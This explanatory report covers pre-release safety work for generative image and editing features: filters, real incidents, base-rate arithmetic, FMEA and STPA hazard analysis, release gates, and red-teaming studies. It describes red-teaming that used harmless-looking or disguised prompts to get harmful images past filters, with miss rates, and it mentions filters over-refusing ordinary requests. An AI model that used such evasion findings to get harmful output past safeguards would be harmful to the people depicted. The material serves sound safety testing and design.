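# Preventing harm to users of generative creative tools before a feature is released

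## How a creative feature is built and where it can harm people

Generative creative tools are functions in design, photo, video, voice and writing software that make new material from a user's prompt or file, such as a background for a portrait, a narration in a chosen voice, or a poster from one line of text. Each runs on a foundation model, a large model trained for general use that can serve many products. A software company adds its own code around the model and sells the combination as a feature, a specific function offered to users. The feature team is the group of people who design, build, test and release it. A safeguard is any measure that makes a harm less likely or less severe.

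The company that builds a creative feature often didn't train the model behind it. Adobe trains its own Firefly models, but it also lets people run some Photoshop features on models from Google, OpenAI and Black Forest Labs. In those cases, Adobe and the model's developer each have only partial control over what the user sees.

### The path of one request

Suppose a small company sells a photo editor with a "Replace background" button that runs on an image model the company rents from OpenAI. The steps in this example follow documented products.

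The feature team controls the whole interface. In Photoshop's version, Generate Background, the user removes the old background, types a description of a new one or leaves the box empty, and picks from several variations. The user can also fill in a flat color or import a picture. These design choices affect risk. A text box lets the user request anything, whereas a menu could limit them to forty studio backdrops. If the user leaves the box empty, a filter has no words to check, and the result depends on the photo and any instructions the team has written behind the scenes.

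The photo comes next, and it may well show someone other than the user. The feature team chooses how much of it leaves the editor. When Adobe added two outside models to Photoshop's Generative Fill, its community manager, Durocher (2025), explained in *Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) and Flux Kontext Pro models* that Photoshop sends the selected area for processing. Sending less of the photo protects privacy but gives the model less information, which matters a good deal for cropped portraits.

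Before the model runs, an input filter checks the prompt or the uploaded file. The company building the feature and the company supplying the model can each have one. The feature team can write any rules it likes for its own filter but can adjust only one setting on the supplier's. According to OpenAI's developer guide *Image generation*, OpenAI filters all prompts and generated images, and the developer can choose between the default setting and a less restrictive one, "low". After a block, OpenAI may tell the developer whether the input or the output caused it and give a broad category, such as harassment, but it does not share its internal labels and scores.

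Up to three parties can write the text that reaches the model. The user types "beach at sunset". The feature team adds hidden instructions, perhaps to keep the person unchanged and match the light. OpenAI adds more when the request includes a mask, the outline that marks which part of the picture to edit. The reference page for the same interface, OpenAI's *Images*, also lists a field for a revised prompt, so the text used to make a picture may differ from what anyone at the software company wrote.

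Many features also give the model assets such as templates, stock photos, fonts and sample layouts. The feature team is responsible for checking these, because the model's supplier tested the model without them. Figma's trouble with its Make Designs feature came from unchecked assets, in this case component files.

The feature team chooses the foundation model and can drop it, but the supplier decides its training data and retirement date. OpenAI retired DALL-E 2 and DALL-E 3 on May 12, 2026 and shut down gpt-image-1 on October 23, so a team that had tested its button on any of these had to test again on a replacement. OpenAI's guide also warns that its current models use a mask as guidance and may not follow its exact shape. This is a safety problem for a background button because an edit that spills past the mask can alter the face of the person in front. The feature team can fix this without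 the supplier by pasting the user's original pixels back over the generated scene.

An output filter then checks the picture before the user sees it. OpenAI runs a general filter, which has to allow for every kind of picture. The feature team can add a more specific one because it knows what the button is for. For example, a button that edits the background should never return a person with a different face or less clothing, so the team can check for those changes.

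The feature team again mostly decides what happens to the result. Adobe's *Create backgrounds with generative AI* describes menu entries for rating a result good or bad and for deleting a variation. The user has to select a variation before going on, which gives them a chance to notice a fault. Both companies influence how results are shared. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, a safety report on the model family in OpenAI's developer guide, describes metadata and an invisible watermark that mark a picture as AI-made. The feature team decides whether its export function keeps the metadata and whether the editor has a public gallery. OpenAI also recommends, but does not require, that developers send a hashed identifier for each end user with every request. Neither company can recall a file once the user has passed it on.

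### Who bears the harm

Some creative features can harm the customers who use them. In April 2026, a user of the design platform Canva ran a poster reading "cats for Palestine" through Magic Layers, a tool that splits a flat image into editable layers. The tool changed the text to "cats for Ukraine", though nobody had asked it to change the wording. A customer who missed the change could have published a message they didn't intend. PetaPixel's *Canva's New AI-Powered Tool Caught Swapping 'Palestine' for 'Ukraine'* (2026) reported that other users reproduced the swap, while "Gaza" came through unchanged.

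A tool's output can also demean its user. For *I don't see myself represented here at all*, Ghosh, Lutz and Caliskan (2024) interviewed 14 users of Stable Diffusion, an openly available image model, about pictures generated from prompts that named the users' own gender or nationality. The users complained of stereotyping, disparagement, dehumanization and erasure, and most of the complaints came from people in already marginalized groups. In a second part of the study, 133 paid participants ranked pictures of "a person" by how well they matched expectations, and consistently placed one of the three pictures most typical of the model's output near the bottom. The data come from 2023 and version 2.1 of the model, so they are better evidence of how users experience this harm than of how often current models cause it.

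A customer who switches models inside the same feature may take on a different legal risk of using copied work, perhaps without realizing it. Adobe's *Photoshop Beta expands Generative Fill* (2025) describes the Firefly models as commercially safe but does not describe the Google and Black Forest Labs models offered beside them that way. Adobe's help page on outside models makes the user responsible for judging whether one suits a project.

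Customers also lose work when an edit overwrites something they wanted to keep, or when a filter refuses or alters a legitimate request (over-blocking). In a post on OpenAI's forum, *Moderation over-refusals on gpt-image-2 with moderation:low*, a developer complained that the developer interface rejected requests that ChatGPT accepted. If this single report is accurate, the feature team receives complaints about refusals that only OpenAI can undo.

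The person in the picture is often not the customer and never agreed to anything. In 2024 Elizabeth Laraki, a speaker at a conference on design and AI, noticed that an advertisement for the event seemed to show her bra, though the original photo did not. According to the organizer's explanation in the AI Incident Database, a public catalog of such cases, a colleague had a square crop of the photo, needed a taller one, and used an AI tool to extend it. The tool filled the new space with a blouse unbuttoned further than the real one. The most serious harm of this sort is the non-consensual intimate image, a sexual or nude image of an identifiable person made or shared without that person's consent. In *New industry recommendations to curb harms of generative AI* (2023), the eSafety Commissioner, Australia's online safety regulator, announced its first reports of sexually explicit content generated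 by students.

A creative feature can also harm people who see or hear the result and take it for real. In January 2024 the Australian broadcaster Nine News showed viewers a picture of Georgie Purcell, a member of the Victorian Parliament, with a bare midriff that was not in the original photo. The picture misled viewers, which is a separate harm from the one to Purcell.

These harms also differ in whether the user intends them. Misuse is harm that the user intends and uses the feature to cause, such as making a sexual image of a classmate. Unprompted harm is harmful output that the user did not ask for, as with Laraki's blouse and the Canva poster. Which safeguards can work depends on the type of harm. A check on prompts may stop a user who asks for nudity, but it does nothing in a case like Laraki's, where nobody mentioned the blouse.

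It can be hard to tell whether a person or the software caused a harmful edit. Nine's news director blamed Photoshop's automation for altering a photo during a routine resizing. Adobe replied, in The New Daily's *Adobe casts doubt on Nine's photo-editing excuse* (2024), that any such change would have needed human intervention and approval. Thomson, a researcher in visual communication at RMIT University, explained that Photoshop's expand feature simply continues the dress if the photo runs from head to hips, but if the photo stops at the neck or mid-torso, the feature has to generate far more and could plausibly produce a bare midriff. So someone may have accepted a change that nobody requested. In 2026, as IBTimes UK's *Former ANTM Contestant Tatiana Elizabeth Slams White Influencer For Swapping Her Head* reported, an influencer blamed an AI content system run by her team for a picture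 built on a photo of Elizabeth, who rejected her apology. The picture alone cannot settle such a dispute, but a record of the prompt and the uploaded file might.

### Why a tested model can make a risky feature

Even thorough testing by a supplier can leave a feature team with untested risks. For its system card, OpenAI wrote prompts meant to produce forbidden images and ran them through its whole system. With Sunburst, the more precise of its two models, 77.0% of the prompts ended in a safe image, 21.9% in a block, and 1.09% in an unsafe image that a user would have seen. For Flare, the faster model, the unsafe share was 1.41%. With Sunburst, moderation stopped 89.1% of sexual prompts and only 10.4% ended in a safe image, so safety in that category came almost entirely from the filters. A team that sets moderation to "low" is running a different configuration, and the card gives no results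 for it.

The card also doesn't cover innocent requests that go wrong, because every prompt in the test was written to elicit a violation. The test left out cases like a user uploading a tightly cropped photo of a conference speaker and asking the tool to make the image taller.

*Measuring What Matters* (Goh, Khoo and colleagues, 2025), written mostly by staff at Singapore's government technology agency, argues for testing a chatbot as the finished application users meet, looking only at what goes in and what comes out. It cites earlier experiments on the parts that companies add to a model. Further training on harmless data weakened a model's safety behavior, and attaching a document search or slightly changing the hidden instructions made some models less safe. The team tested two chatbots this way before public release, using 1,600 basic prompts and 33,600 harder variants, and the two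 responded quite differently because their configuration and context differed. None of this work involved images, but a background button also changes what the model receives, through hidden instructions, masks and crops, so it probably affects safety in some cases.

Changing the model itself raises a more serious version of the same problem. *Current Model Cards Are Insufficient for Downstream Governance of Open-Weight Foundation Models* (2026) offers a template for safety documents in which a supplier's findings apply only to one specific release. Under this template, anyone who fine-tunes that model, merges it with another or distills it into a smaller one has to evaluate the resulting model again.

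Doing this work before release should also be cheaper, though this is based on reasoning, not measured costs. While a feature is still private, the team can change models, replace the text box with a menu or drop the function without taking anything from customers. After release, other people have already seen the harmful pictures, and the same repair takes a function away from people who use it properly. Gizmodo's *Canva Admits Its AI Tool Removed 'Palestine' From Designs* reports that Canva undertook an investigation, a fix, an apology, an audit and a review of its internal testing after the poster incident. Testing the tool on posters with place names might well have exposed the fault. Hazard analysis, which means working through a design to find what could fail, helps a team think of such tests. Some failures, though, are too rare to find with any test a team could afford.

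### What filters and clean test runs leave behind

A filter can let a harmful output through, which is a false negative, or block a harmless one, which is a false positive. The number of each depends heavily on prevalence, the share of real outputs that are harmful.

Suppose a feature makes 1,000,000 outputs a day, of which 0.1% are harmful. Its output filter catches 95% of the harmful outputs and wrongly blocks 1% of the harmless ones.

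| | Blocked | Shown | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 950 | 50 | 1,000 |
| Harmless | 9,990 | 989,010 | 999,000 |
| Total | 10,940 | 989,060 | 1,000,000 |

Only 950 of the 10,940 blocks are correct, about 9%. The filter is not a bad one. Harmless outputs outnumber harmful ones by 999 to 1, so even a small error rate among them swamps the correct catches. In general, with prevalence *p*, a catch rate *s* and a false-positive rate *f*, the share of blocks that are correct is

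*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

If a team tests the same filter on a set that is half harmful and half harmless, 99% of its blocks will be correct, and the team may be surprised by the complaints after launch. Cutting the false-positive rate from 1% to 0.1% would raise the share of correct blocks in real use to about 49%.

Whether the original trade-off is acceptable depends on the harm. The filter blocks between ten and eleven harmless outputs for each harmful one it stops. That seems acceptable when the harmful output is an intimate image of a stranger, but not when it is a tasteless joke. The team needs both error rates to decide. OpenAI's system card doesn't report how often ordinary requests are wrongly blocked, so the team has to measure that on its own traffic.

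Goh and colleagues warn that a perfect test score does not mean zero risk. If the team tests the whole feature, filters included, and sees no harmful output, the rule of three gives an upper bound on the true rate of harmful outputs. If that rate is *p* and the tests are independent, the chance that *n* tests produce no harmful output is (1 − *p*)^*n*. Setting that chance to 5% and taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3. For small *p*, ln(1 − *p*) ≈ −*p*, so *p* ≈ 3/*n*. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no harmful output would be below 5%, so 3/*n* is a 95% upper bound.

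For 25,000 clean tests the bound is 3/25,000, or 120 harmful outputs per million. The feature in the example could still produce 120 a day. Lowering the bound to 50 per million takes 60,000 clean tests, and lowering it to one per million takes three million.

Even these figures hold only if the tests resemble real use. Testing 25,000 wide-angle portraits doesn't show how often cropped ones are harmful, and 25,000 rewordings of a hundred prompts may provide little more evidence than a hundred tests, for which the bound is 3%. Teams that test at this scale usually use software to grade the outputs, and Goh and colleagues advise checking that software against human judgments. If the software detects only 80% of the harmful outputs, the bound for 25,000 clean tests rises from 120 per million to 150 per million.

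## Hazard analysis of an image generator before release

Safety engineers developed hazard analysis for systems such as aircraft and nuclear plants, and researchers have since applied two of their methods to AI products. In failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA), analysts list the ways each step of a process can fail and score each failure. In system-theoretic process analysis (STPA), they start with unacceptable losses and work back to the decisions, by people or software, that could cause them.

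### A trial on text-to-image tools

Rismani, Shelby and colleagues (2023), in *Beyond the ML Model*, tried both methods on text-to-image tools from the time of Google's Parti and the first Stable Diffusion. Four of the six authors worked at Google Research. The models have changed since, so the specific hazards are partly out of date, but few other studies describe in any detail how these methods work on a creative product.

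To learn how people built and used such tools, the researchers held workshops with 15 professional artists from six countries, including filmmakers and digital artists, and interviewed eight people who had developed, evaluated or managed the release of text-to-image systems. They then did the analyses themselves, covering three stages: preparing the training data, combining the model with an input filter and an output filter in a public demo, and a filmmaker using that demo to storyboard a video for a client. The lead author spent 10 to 12 hours on each method at each stage.

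| Stage | Failures listed with FMEA | Unsafe actions listed with STPA |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing training data | 22 | 22 |
| Combining the model with its filters | 14 | 16 |
| A filmmaker using the demo | 11 | 9 |

Both methods found filters that removed too little or too much. One failure was new to the researchers. A filter meant to drop non-English text from the training data might also drop recently coined English words. Many such words come from marginalized groups, so the tool could fail to recognize words that artists from those groups use.

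STPA also revealed possible coordination problems between teams. The responsible-AI staff might deliver their filtering rules too late for the product team to use them, and the product team might tune the model without seeing what the output filter had blocked. No test of the model alone would reveal either problem. The analysis used no details of the model's internals, which any company that rents its model from a supplier would also lack.

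The authors call the work a proof of concept. None of them had ten years' experience in safety engineering, and the artists and developers supplied information but did not take part in the analysis. The authors checked their lists against published research, which can show that a hazard is plausible but not that the list is complete. The study is decent evidence that one analyst can produce a varied list of plausible hazards in a day or two per method and stage. Because the authors didn't change a product and count the harms afterwards, it is no evidence that the resulting product is safer.

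### Scoring failures one step at a time

Suppose a photo editor has a feature that extends a portrait beyond its frame. A user uploads a head-and-shoulders crop and drags the frame downward, and the feature draws a body to fill the space. Elizabeth Laraki's conference photo went wrong in a similar way.

An FMEA of this button starts with its steps:

1. The user chooses a photo and a new frame.
2. The software prepares the mask and the hidden instructions.
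3. The model fills the empty space.
4. The output filter checks the result.
5. The user accepts and exports it.

The team asks how each step could fail completely, work only partly, do too much, get worse over time or do something unintended. At step 3, the model might draw a lower neckline than the real one. At step 4, the filter might catch nudity but pass an unbuttoned blouse, or it might reject an ordinary picture of a swimmer.

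The team then writes down the effect of each failure and scores its severity from 1 to 10. Next, it records the cause and scores how often that cause is likely to occur. Here the cause is that a tight crop shows little clothing, so the model has to fill in the rest, and it may do this worse for some people than for others. Ghosh and colleagues cite an earlier analysis, by two of them, which found that Stable Diffusion heavily sexualized women of color. A team that gives all portraits a single occurrence score could therefore set it far too low for some of the people in its customers' photos.

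The third score is for detection, and it runs the opposite way from what one might expect: 1 means the team will almost certainly notice the failure and 10 means it almost certainly won't. The product of the three scores is the risk priority number:

risk priority number = severity × occurrence × detection.

The risk priority number is the product of the severity, occurrence and detection scores, and ranges from 1 to 1,000. If the team gives the invented neckline a severity of 9, an occurrence of 4 and a detection score of 6, the result is 216. Teams usually work down the list from the highest number.

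Ranking hazards by multiplying their scores can put the wrong hazard first. In their tables, Rismani and colleagues scored a missing filter for sensitive training data at 10 × 4 × 2 = 80, and a filter that removes too much harmless data at 8 × 7 × 2 = 112. A team using this ranking would address the shrunken dataset before a model that might reproduce people's sensitive data.

Multiplying the scores is a problem because they are ranks. A severity of 10 is worse than a severity of 8, but nobody has shown that it is 1.25 times as bad, which the multiplication assumes. If the team had labeled those two severity levels 100 and 40 instead, the hazards and the order of the levels would be the same, but the products would be 800 and 560 and the ranking of the hazards would reverse.

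Very different hazards can also get the same score, because the 1,000 possible combinations of scores give only 120 different products. A catastrophic failure that is rare and fairly easy to spot scores 10 × 2 × 3 = 60, and a mild one that is more common and harder to spot scores 3 × 4 × 5 = 60. The detection score is also a problem when detection happens after release. In the study, the listed control for several filter failures was monitoring user feedback. That may help the next person, but an intimate image has already caused harm by the time someone complains.

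The severity scores are judgments too, and they depend on whose interests the analysts consider. Rismani and colleagues gave a 6 to a prompt filter that misses inappropriate language and a 7 to one that rejects acceptable prompts. Scoring the second failure higher is defensible for artists trying to get their work done, but it would be hard to defend to the person in the photo.

A simple fix is to look at severity first. The team gives every failure with a severity of 9 or 10 a safeguard and a release test, whatever the product of its scores, and uses that product only to rank the remaining failures.

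### Looking for unsafe decisions

FMEA works best for accidents caused by a component failing. STPA is based on the view, summarized in *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026), that most accidents in complex, software-heavy systems begin with unsafe interactions and inadequate control, and can happen without any component failing. *From Silos to Systems* (Rismani, Dobbe and Moon, 2024) adapts STPA's four steps to AI, using the same storyboarding case and two medical systems.

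The analysts first name the losses. A loss occurs when someone's values are disregarded or violated, so it need not involve injury or damage. In the 2023 study, the losses were creativity, diversity, accessibility, efficiency, quality and reputation. This list came from conversations with artists and developers, and it reflects their concerns. It has no entry for the person in a picture, so a sexual image of a real person would count only as a loss of things like quality and reputation. For the portrait button, the team has to add that the person in the photo loses control over how their body appears.

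The team derives hazards from the losses. Hazards are states of the system that could lead to a loss. The main hazard here is that the editor shows or exports a picture in which a real person's body is more exposed than in the original.

Next, the team draws a diagram of who controls what. A controller can be a person, an organization or a piece of software. The product manager decides whether to release the button. The feature team sets the hidden instructions and the filter's threshold. The filter controls which pictures reach the user, and the user chooses the frame and accepts the result. Downward arrows show control actions, and upward arrows show feedback such as test results, filter logs and complaints.

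The third step is to go through each control action and ask when it would be unsafe. An action can be unsafe because the controller fails to take it, because the controller takes it at all, because it comes too early or too late, or because it stops too soon or lasts too long. For the portrait button, these might include:

- The feature team gives the model no instruction about clothing when a crop ends at the neck.
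- The product manager approves the release while the tests on cropped portraits are unfinished.
- The safety staff send their clothing rule after the feature team has frozen the filter settings.
- The user stops checking after looking at the face, and exports the picture.

Finally, the team works out why each of these might happen. The manager may be looking at a dashboard that counts blocked nudity. An unbuttoned blouse doesn't count as nudity, so the dashboard shows zero and the manager concludes that the tool is safe. The release report must therefore count changes in how much of a person's body is exposed. The user may believe that the tool adds only background, so the editor must show the generated area beside the original and ask the user to approve it.

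An FMEA could easily miss the problem with the dashboard, since every part worked as designed. But STPA produces no scores, so the team still has to decide what to fix first. In *From Silos to Systems*, Rismani and colleagues also describe a way hazards arise that they consider specific to AI: the model changes through retraining, an update or wider use, and the safeguards aren't adjusted to match. A team that rents its model should expect this and repeat the analysis whenever the supplier replaces the model.

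### Tests that stop a release

Either analysis protects people only if it changes what the team releases. One way to ensure this is to define, for each hazard, a test result that would stop the release. The scores and limits below are illustrative.

| Hazard | Severity × occurrence × detection | Safeguard | The release stops if |
|---|---|---|---|
| The extension shows an adult with barer skin or more revealing clothes than in the original | 9 × 4 × 6 = 216 | Extend only a short way past visible clothing; compare exposure before and after | One such picture appears in 3,000 extensions of cropped portraits |
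| The extension sexualizes a child | 10 × 2 × 5 = 100 | Decline to extend anyone who may be under 18 | The age check passes any of 3,000 lawful portraits of minors, with the generator disconnected |
| A user retries until a stranger appears undressed | 10 × 3 × 4 = 120 | No text box; a cap on retries; an output filter | Any tester who tries this succeeds |
| The filter refuses ordinary portraits, such as those of swimmers | 4 × 8 × 7 = 224 | Set the threshold using ordinary photos | It refuses more than 2% of them, or refuses one group much more often than another |
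| A manager approves the release without the portrait results | None (found with STPA) | The release form cannot close without them | The results are missing or come from an older model |

Ranking the hazards only by likelihood multiplied by severity puts refusing requests for images of swimmers first and sexualizing a child last. Sorting by severity correctly puts the harms to the child and the stranger at the top.

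The portrait team has a legal reason to disconnect the generator when it runs the test for children. Thorn's *Safety by Design for Generative AI* (2024), a set of measures from a child-safety nonprofit and its partners, warns that even attempting to generate child sexual abuse material in a test may raise issues under local law, and advises teams to consult lawyers. As a workaround, it describes testing separately whether a model can make adult sexual content and whether it can depict children. A model that does both well, and combines ideas well, may also be able to produce the abuse material. The portrait team can be more cautious by generating nothing and checking only whether its software would have stopped the request.

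If none of 3,000 test portraits is sexualized, the true rate could still be about one in 1,000, by the rule of three. The team could run more tests, but it would probably do better to limit how much of the body the model has to invent.

### Remove, narrow, filter, warn

The usual order of preference among safeguards is to remove the risky function, narrow it, filter its inputs and outputs, and, as a last resort, warn the user. Safeguards earlier in this order depend on fewer things going right.

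If the button for extending a photo adds only scenery, the team no longer has to anticipate every crop and neckline. If it also draws bodies, but only a short way past the visible clothing, the model has less to fill in. A filter has to recognize each bad picture, including kinds that nobody on the team has seen, and it blocks some harmless pictures and misses some harmful ones. A warning works only if the user reads it and cares. The person in the photo never sees it, and a user who wants a sexual image of a classmate will click past it.

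Controls higher in the order tend to take more away from customers. Removing body extension, for example, also takes it from a designer who needs a taller crop of a model in a winter coat. The severity of the harm should therefore decide how far down the order a team may go. If a poster might come out ugly, a preview and an undo button are enough. If the age check in the table can't pass its test, the team should remove body extension, because a filter that only usually blocks sexual images of children is not good enough.

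Thorn sorts its measures by expected impact and by how much cooperation between organizations they need. It rates detecting abusive material in inputs and outputs as "significant", and a company can do this alone. It also rates red teaming as "significant". Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system produce harmful output so that the faults can be fixed, and Thorn wants it done throughout development instead of just before launch. Thorn rates messages that try to deter users as only "incremental", along with staged release, which means giving a feature to a small share of users first and widening access as results come in.

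Thorn's advice to companies that host models still follows something close to the usual order. Thorn advises them never to host a model built to create child sexual abuse material, and to hold back any other model that fails the safety assessment until someone has fixed it. If a fix is impractical, the company can let people use the model only on its own servers, where it can filter prompts and nobody can download a copy.

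Apple's Image Playground, which makes pictures from descriptions and photos of people, is an example of narrowing in a consumer product. It launched in December 2024 with cartoon and illustration styles but no photorealistic one. This limit makes it much harder to produce a fake that passes for a photograph, even when a harmful prompt gets past the filters. Apple still needed other safeguards against demeaning cartoons of real people and stereotypes in how the app draws people.

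A company may also later widen a feature that it had kept narrow. In 2025 Apple added an option to send a description or photo to ChatGPT and ask for any style the user could describe. This replaced a short menu with an open request and brought in another company's model. A change like this is effectively a new feature and needs a new hazard analysis.

### Can a team foresee what people will do with an open-ended tool?

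A skeptic could accept hazard analysis for a portrait button and still doubt that it works for a general image generator. People can type anything into a text box, so the skeptic would expect the team to list the harms it happens to think of and miss the serious one.

In their storyboarding case, Rismani and colleagues concluded that "use of the demo" was too vague to analyze, because nobody could say which hazards anyone controlled within it. So they limited the analysis to one specific output, a storyboard being turned into a published video. This made the controls easy to name: the prompts the artist enters, the filters, and the decision to publish. A team with an open-ended tool can do the same for a dozen outputs that matter, such as edited photos of real people, pictures of children, and images of news events.

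This answer is good but incomplete, because the team still has to pick the right dozen. Past incidents can help it choose. In *RiskLens*, Tang, Zhang and Huang (2026) built a system that matches a new product against 2,034 recorded AI incidents by features such as the type of technology, field of use and kind of output. They trained it on data up to October 2024 and tested it on 150 products from the following twenty months. For 128 of those products, GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, rated the system's top suggestion more relevant than that of a simple text search.

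The result suggests that past incidents are informative about new products, but the evidence is weaker than it looks. GPT-4o had also supplied the relevance scores used to train the system, and the human check covered only 50 comparisons. More importantly, the judge rated only relevance, and nobody checked whether the 150 products later caused the harms in question, as a test of foresight would require.

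Some harms will surprise any team, which is a reason to release in stages. But the team that designs a tool partly controls how open-ended it is, and if the team finds a feature impossible to analyze, it can take that as a reason to narrow the feature.

### Help with listing harms, and getting teams to use it

Several recent studies test whether software can help people write better lists of hazards. In the best controlled of these, *Privy*, Lee, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked 24 practitioners who were not privacy experts to assess the privacy risks of a proposed product, either a meeting assistant or a tool for choosing who sees a social media post. Half used a written template and half used a version that offered AI suggestions. Thirteen privacy experts then rated the reports without knowing which version had been used for each.

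On a six-point scale, the experts rated the relevance of the risks at 5.09 for the AI-assisted reports and 4.06 for the template, and the practicality of the proposed safeguards at 4.42 and 3.42. The practitioners found the two versions about equally useful, so a team may not be able to tell on its own that its analysis is weak. The products were concepts and the harms all concerned privacy, so the result may not carry over to sexualized portraits. It is still a good reason to have an outsider read the list.

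Using AI to help with hazard analysis creates new hazards. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* applies STPA to AI-assisted analysis tools and finds hazards such as a report released with unresolved errors, or a product description altered to influence the result. *An LLM-Integrated Framework for Completion, Management, and Tracing of STPA* (2025) leaves open how engineers interpret and check what the AI writes. If they mostly approve it without checking, the team will miss hazards that the AI missed.

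Many teams don't want to do a hazard analysis at all. For *I Don't Think RAI Applies to My Model* (2025), Nahar, Yang and colleagues spent about 22 hours in 2023 observing meetings and working sessions at a technology organization that had well-developed templates for assessing harm. The data scientists largely ignored the templates. One developer said she would use them only if the organization made her. One team filled them in after the fact to show clients that it had complied.

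To make the task harder to dismiss, a follow-up study had 29 practitioners list possible harms in their own projects, first without help and then after reading AI-written stories about harms that such a project might cause. Some read plain stories, and others read vivid ones with a surprising and severe outcome. On average, those who read vivid stories spent 16.6 minutes on the second task and added 1.38 new categories of harm, while those who read plain stories spent 8.3 minutes and added 0.31. One participant had ruled out stereotyping as irrelevant to the system, but added it to his list after reading a story and thinking of his wife's country.

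A list with more categories isn't necessarily better. Nahar and colleagues found the vivid stories slightly less relevant than the plain ones because some were too dramatic, and a team could waste effort on far-fetched harms. Only nine people replied to a follow-up two months later, too few to show whether the stories had a lasting effect on anyone's work. A true story about a conference speaker's blouse may help a feature team as much as an invented one. A test that can stop the release gives even an unwilling team a reason to do the analysis before launch, when the team can still change the feature.

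## Red-teaming experiments with harmless-looking prompts

A hazard analysis lists what might go wrong with a feature, and the team then has to run the feature to see what does. Red teaming often starts from requests that a malicious user would make, but this approach misses harmful output that users didn't ask for. To find these cases, testers look for prompts that seem safe but produce unsafe output.

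### A public search for harmful pictures

*Adversarial Nibbler* (Quaye, Parrish and colleagues, 2024) describes a competition that opened this search to the public from July to October 2023. The organizers advertised on X and on Kaggle, a site for data-science contests, and ran six hackathons at colleges. They offered places on a leaderboard and a chance to publish at a workshop. In all, 214 people tried at least one prompt and 88 submitted something. Web traffic suggests that more than half of the participants were in North America and almost none in Africa.

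A participant typed a prompt and saw up to 12 images from DALL-E 2 and four versions of Stable Diffusion, without knowing which model made each one. Anyone who found a harmful image could submit it, along with the kind of harm, the group it targeted, the trick used (if any) and a plain description of the image. Five professional safety raters then judged each submission. Participants earned the most points when the raters called the prompt safe and the image unsafe.

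Participants tried about 12,000 different prompts and submitted 1,518 prompt-image pairs. One participant submitted more than a third of the pairs, so the organizers analyzed only a sample of that person's submissions.

| Harm in the image | Reported by participants | Reported by at least one of five raters | Reported by at least three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sexually explicit | 821 | 828 | 769 |
| Stereotypes and bias | 407 | 150 | 3 |
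| Violent or graphic | 322 | 386 | 214 |
| Hate symbols and harassment | 36 | 119 | 4 |
| Other | 94 | 278 | 38 |

The organizers didn't record participants' age, gender or ethnicity, so they could compare only the participants as a group with the raters. The two groups mostly agreed about sexual images but hardly ever about stereotypes. Quaye and colleagues suggest that personal background shapes what people see as a stereotype, and they acknowledge that their raters were probably less varied than the participants. A company that relied on a majority vote of trained raters would have recorded three cases of stereotyping, while participants reported 407.

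Automatic filters also missed many harmful images. Of the roughly 1,070 images that people judged harmful, a set of proprietary filters passed about 150 (14%) as safe, and the free safety checker that comes with Stable Diffusion passed about 640 (60%). The proprietary filters caught more than 99% of the sexual images but only 59% of the violent ones. A team that tested its filter on nudity alone would greatly overestimate how well it works.

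Not all of these harms were accidents, since the raters judged nearly half of the submitted prompts unsafe, often because they recognized a disguised request. Based on the published percentages, only about 470 pairs had a prompt that most raters thought safe and an image that most did not. Those pairs give a feature team useful cases to investigate, but they don't show how often accidents happen, because participants were trying to produce harmful images and submitted only the ones they thought harmful.

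### Scoring a picture against its prompt

Five people can't judge every test image, so a team also needs a score that software can calculate. Hao, Srinivasan and colleagues (2025), in *Harm Amplification in Text-to-Image Models*, propose one that compares the output with the request. Harm amplification occurs when the output is more harmful than the prompt:

*H*(image) > *H*(prompt) + *τ*

Here *H* is a measure of harm and *τ* is a margin that the team chooses. The comparison separates a bloody picture made for a horror poster from the same picture made for a cookery leaflet.

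Suppose a customer asks for a portrait of a nurse. On a scale from 0 to 1 for sexual content, a text filter scores the prompt at 0.05 and an image filter scores the picture at 0.42. The gap may mean little, because the two filters may use the scale differently. Hao and colleagues offer three ways to address this problem.

**Distribution-based thresholds** compare the picture with what similar prompts usually produce. The researchers took 497,157 prompts from internal product testing and made four images from each with Stable Diffusion 2.1. They sorted the prompts into five equal bands by text score, found the image score that 95% of each band's images fell below, and fitted a straight line to the five results. If the line gives a threshold of 0.30 for the lowest band, the nurse picture's score of 0.42 counts as amplification. The same picture would pass if its prompt scored 0.50, because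 that prompt would belong in the third band, where the threshold might be 0.54.

About 5% of the reference images will exceed the threshold whether the model is good or bad. If the model often sexualizes nurses, an image of a sexualized nurse will count as normal. A team should therefore set its thresholds once, check them against human judgment, and keep the same thresholds when it changes models.

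The **bucket flip** method sorts both scores into the same five bands and checks whether the picture falls in a higher band than the prompt. The nurse prompt is in the lowest band and the picture is in the third, so the harm has grown. The method works even if a supplier reports only "low", "medium" or "high", but it assumes that a given score represents the same level of harm in both filters. It is also crude near the edges of the bands, because it counts a rise from 0.19 to 0.21 but not one from 0.21 to 0.39.

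A team without safety filters can use **co-embedding**, which relies on CLIP, an open model that represents text and images as points in the same space. The method measures how close the prompt and the picture each are to a list of harmful words. With two words, for example, the prompt's similarity scores might be 0.10 and 0.14, averaging 0.12, and the picture's 0.22 and 0.26, averaging 0.24. The rise of 0.12 counts as amplification if the team has set the threshold *τ* at 0.08. The researchers used 15 words for each kind of harm.

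The methods were tested on 1,125 prompt-image pairs from Adversarial Nibbler. Harm counted as amplified if a larger share of raters saw it in the image than in the prompt. Precision is the share of a method's flags that were correct, and recall is the share of real cases it found.

| Method | Sexual content: precision / recall | Violence: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Distribution-based thresholds | 0.86 / 0.99 | 0.46 / 0.83 |
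| Bucket flip | 0.91 / 0.95 | 0.71 / 0.55 |
| Co-embedding | 0.59 / 0.92 | 0.32 / 0.57 |

The first two methods are good enough to sort test images for sexual content. For violence, a team must either miss almost half of the cases or accept that more than half of the flags are wrong. The results for co-embedding are weak, and even these somewhat overstate its accuracy, because the researchers chose its cutoff on the same pairs they used to test it.

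Images that appeared to show women were sexualized beyond the prompt significantly more often than images that appeared to show men. There was no significant difference for violence. Software guessed the gender of the people shown. The prompts came from participants looking for failures, so some of the gap may reflect what those participants chose to try. The gap is still a strong reason to compare results for women and men before release.

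For a photo editor, the definition should change so that the team compares the output with the uploaded photo as well as the prompt, because an AI edit changed Elizabeth Laraki's clothing in a picture without any instruction about clothing.

### Automating the search

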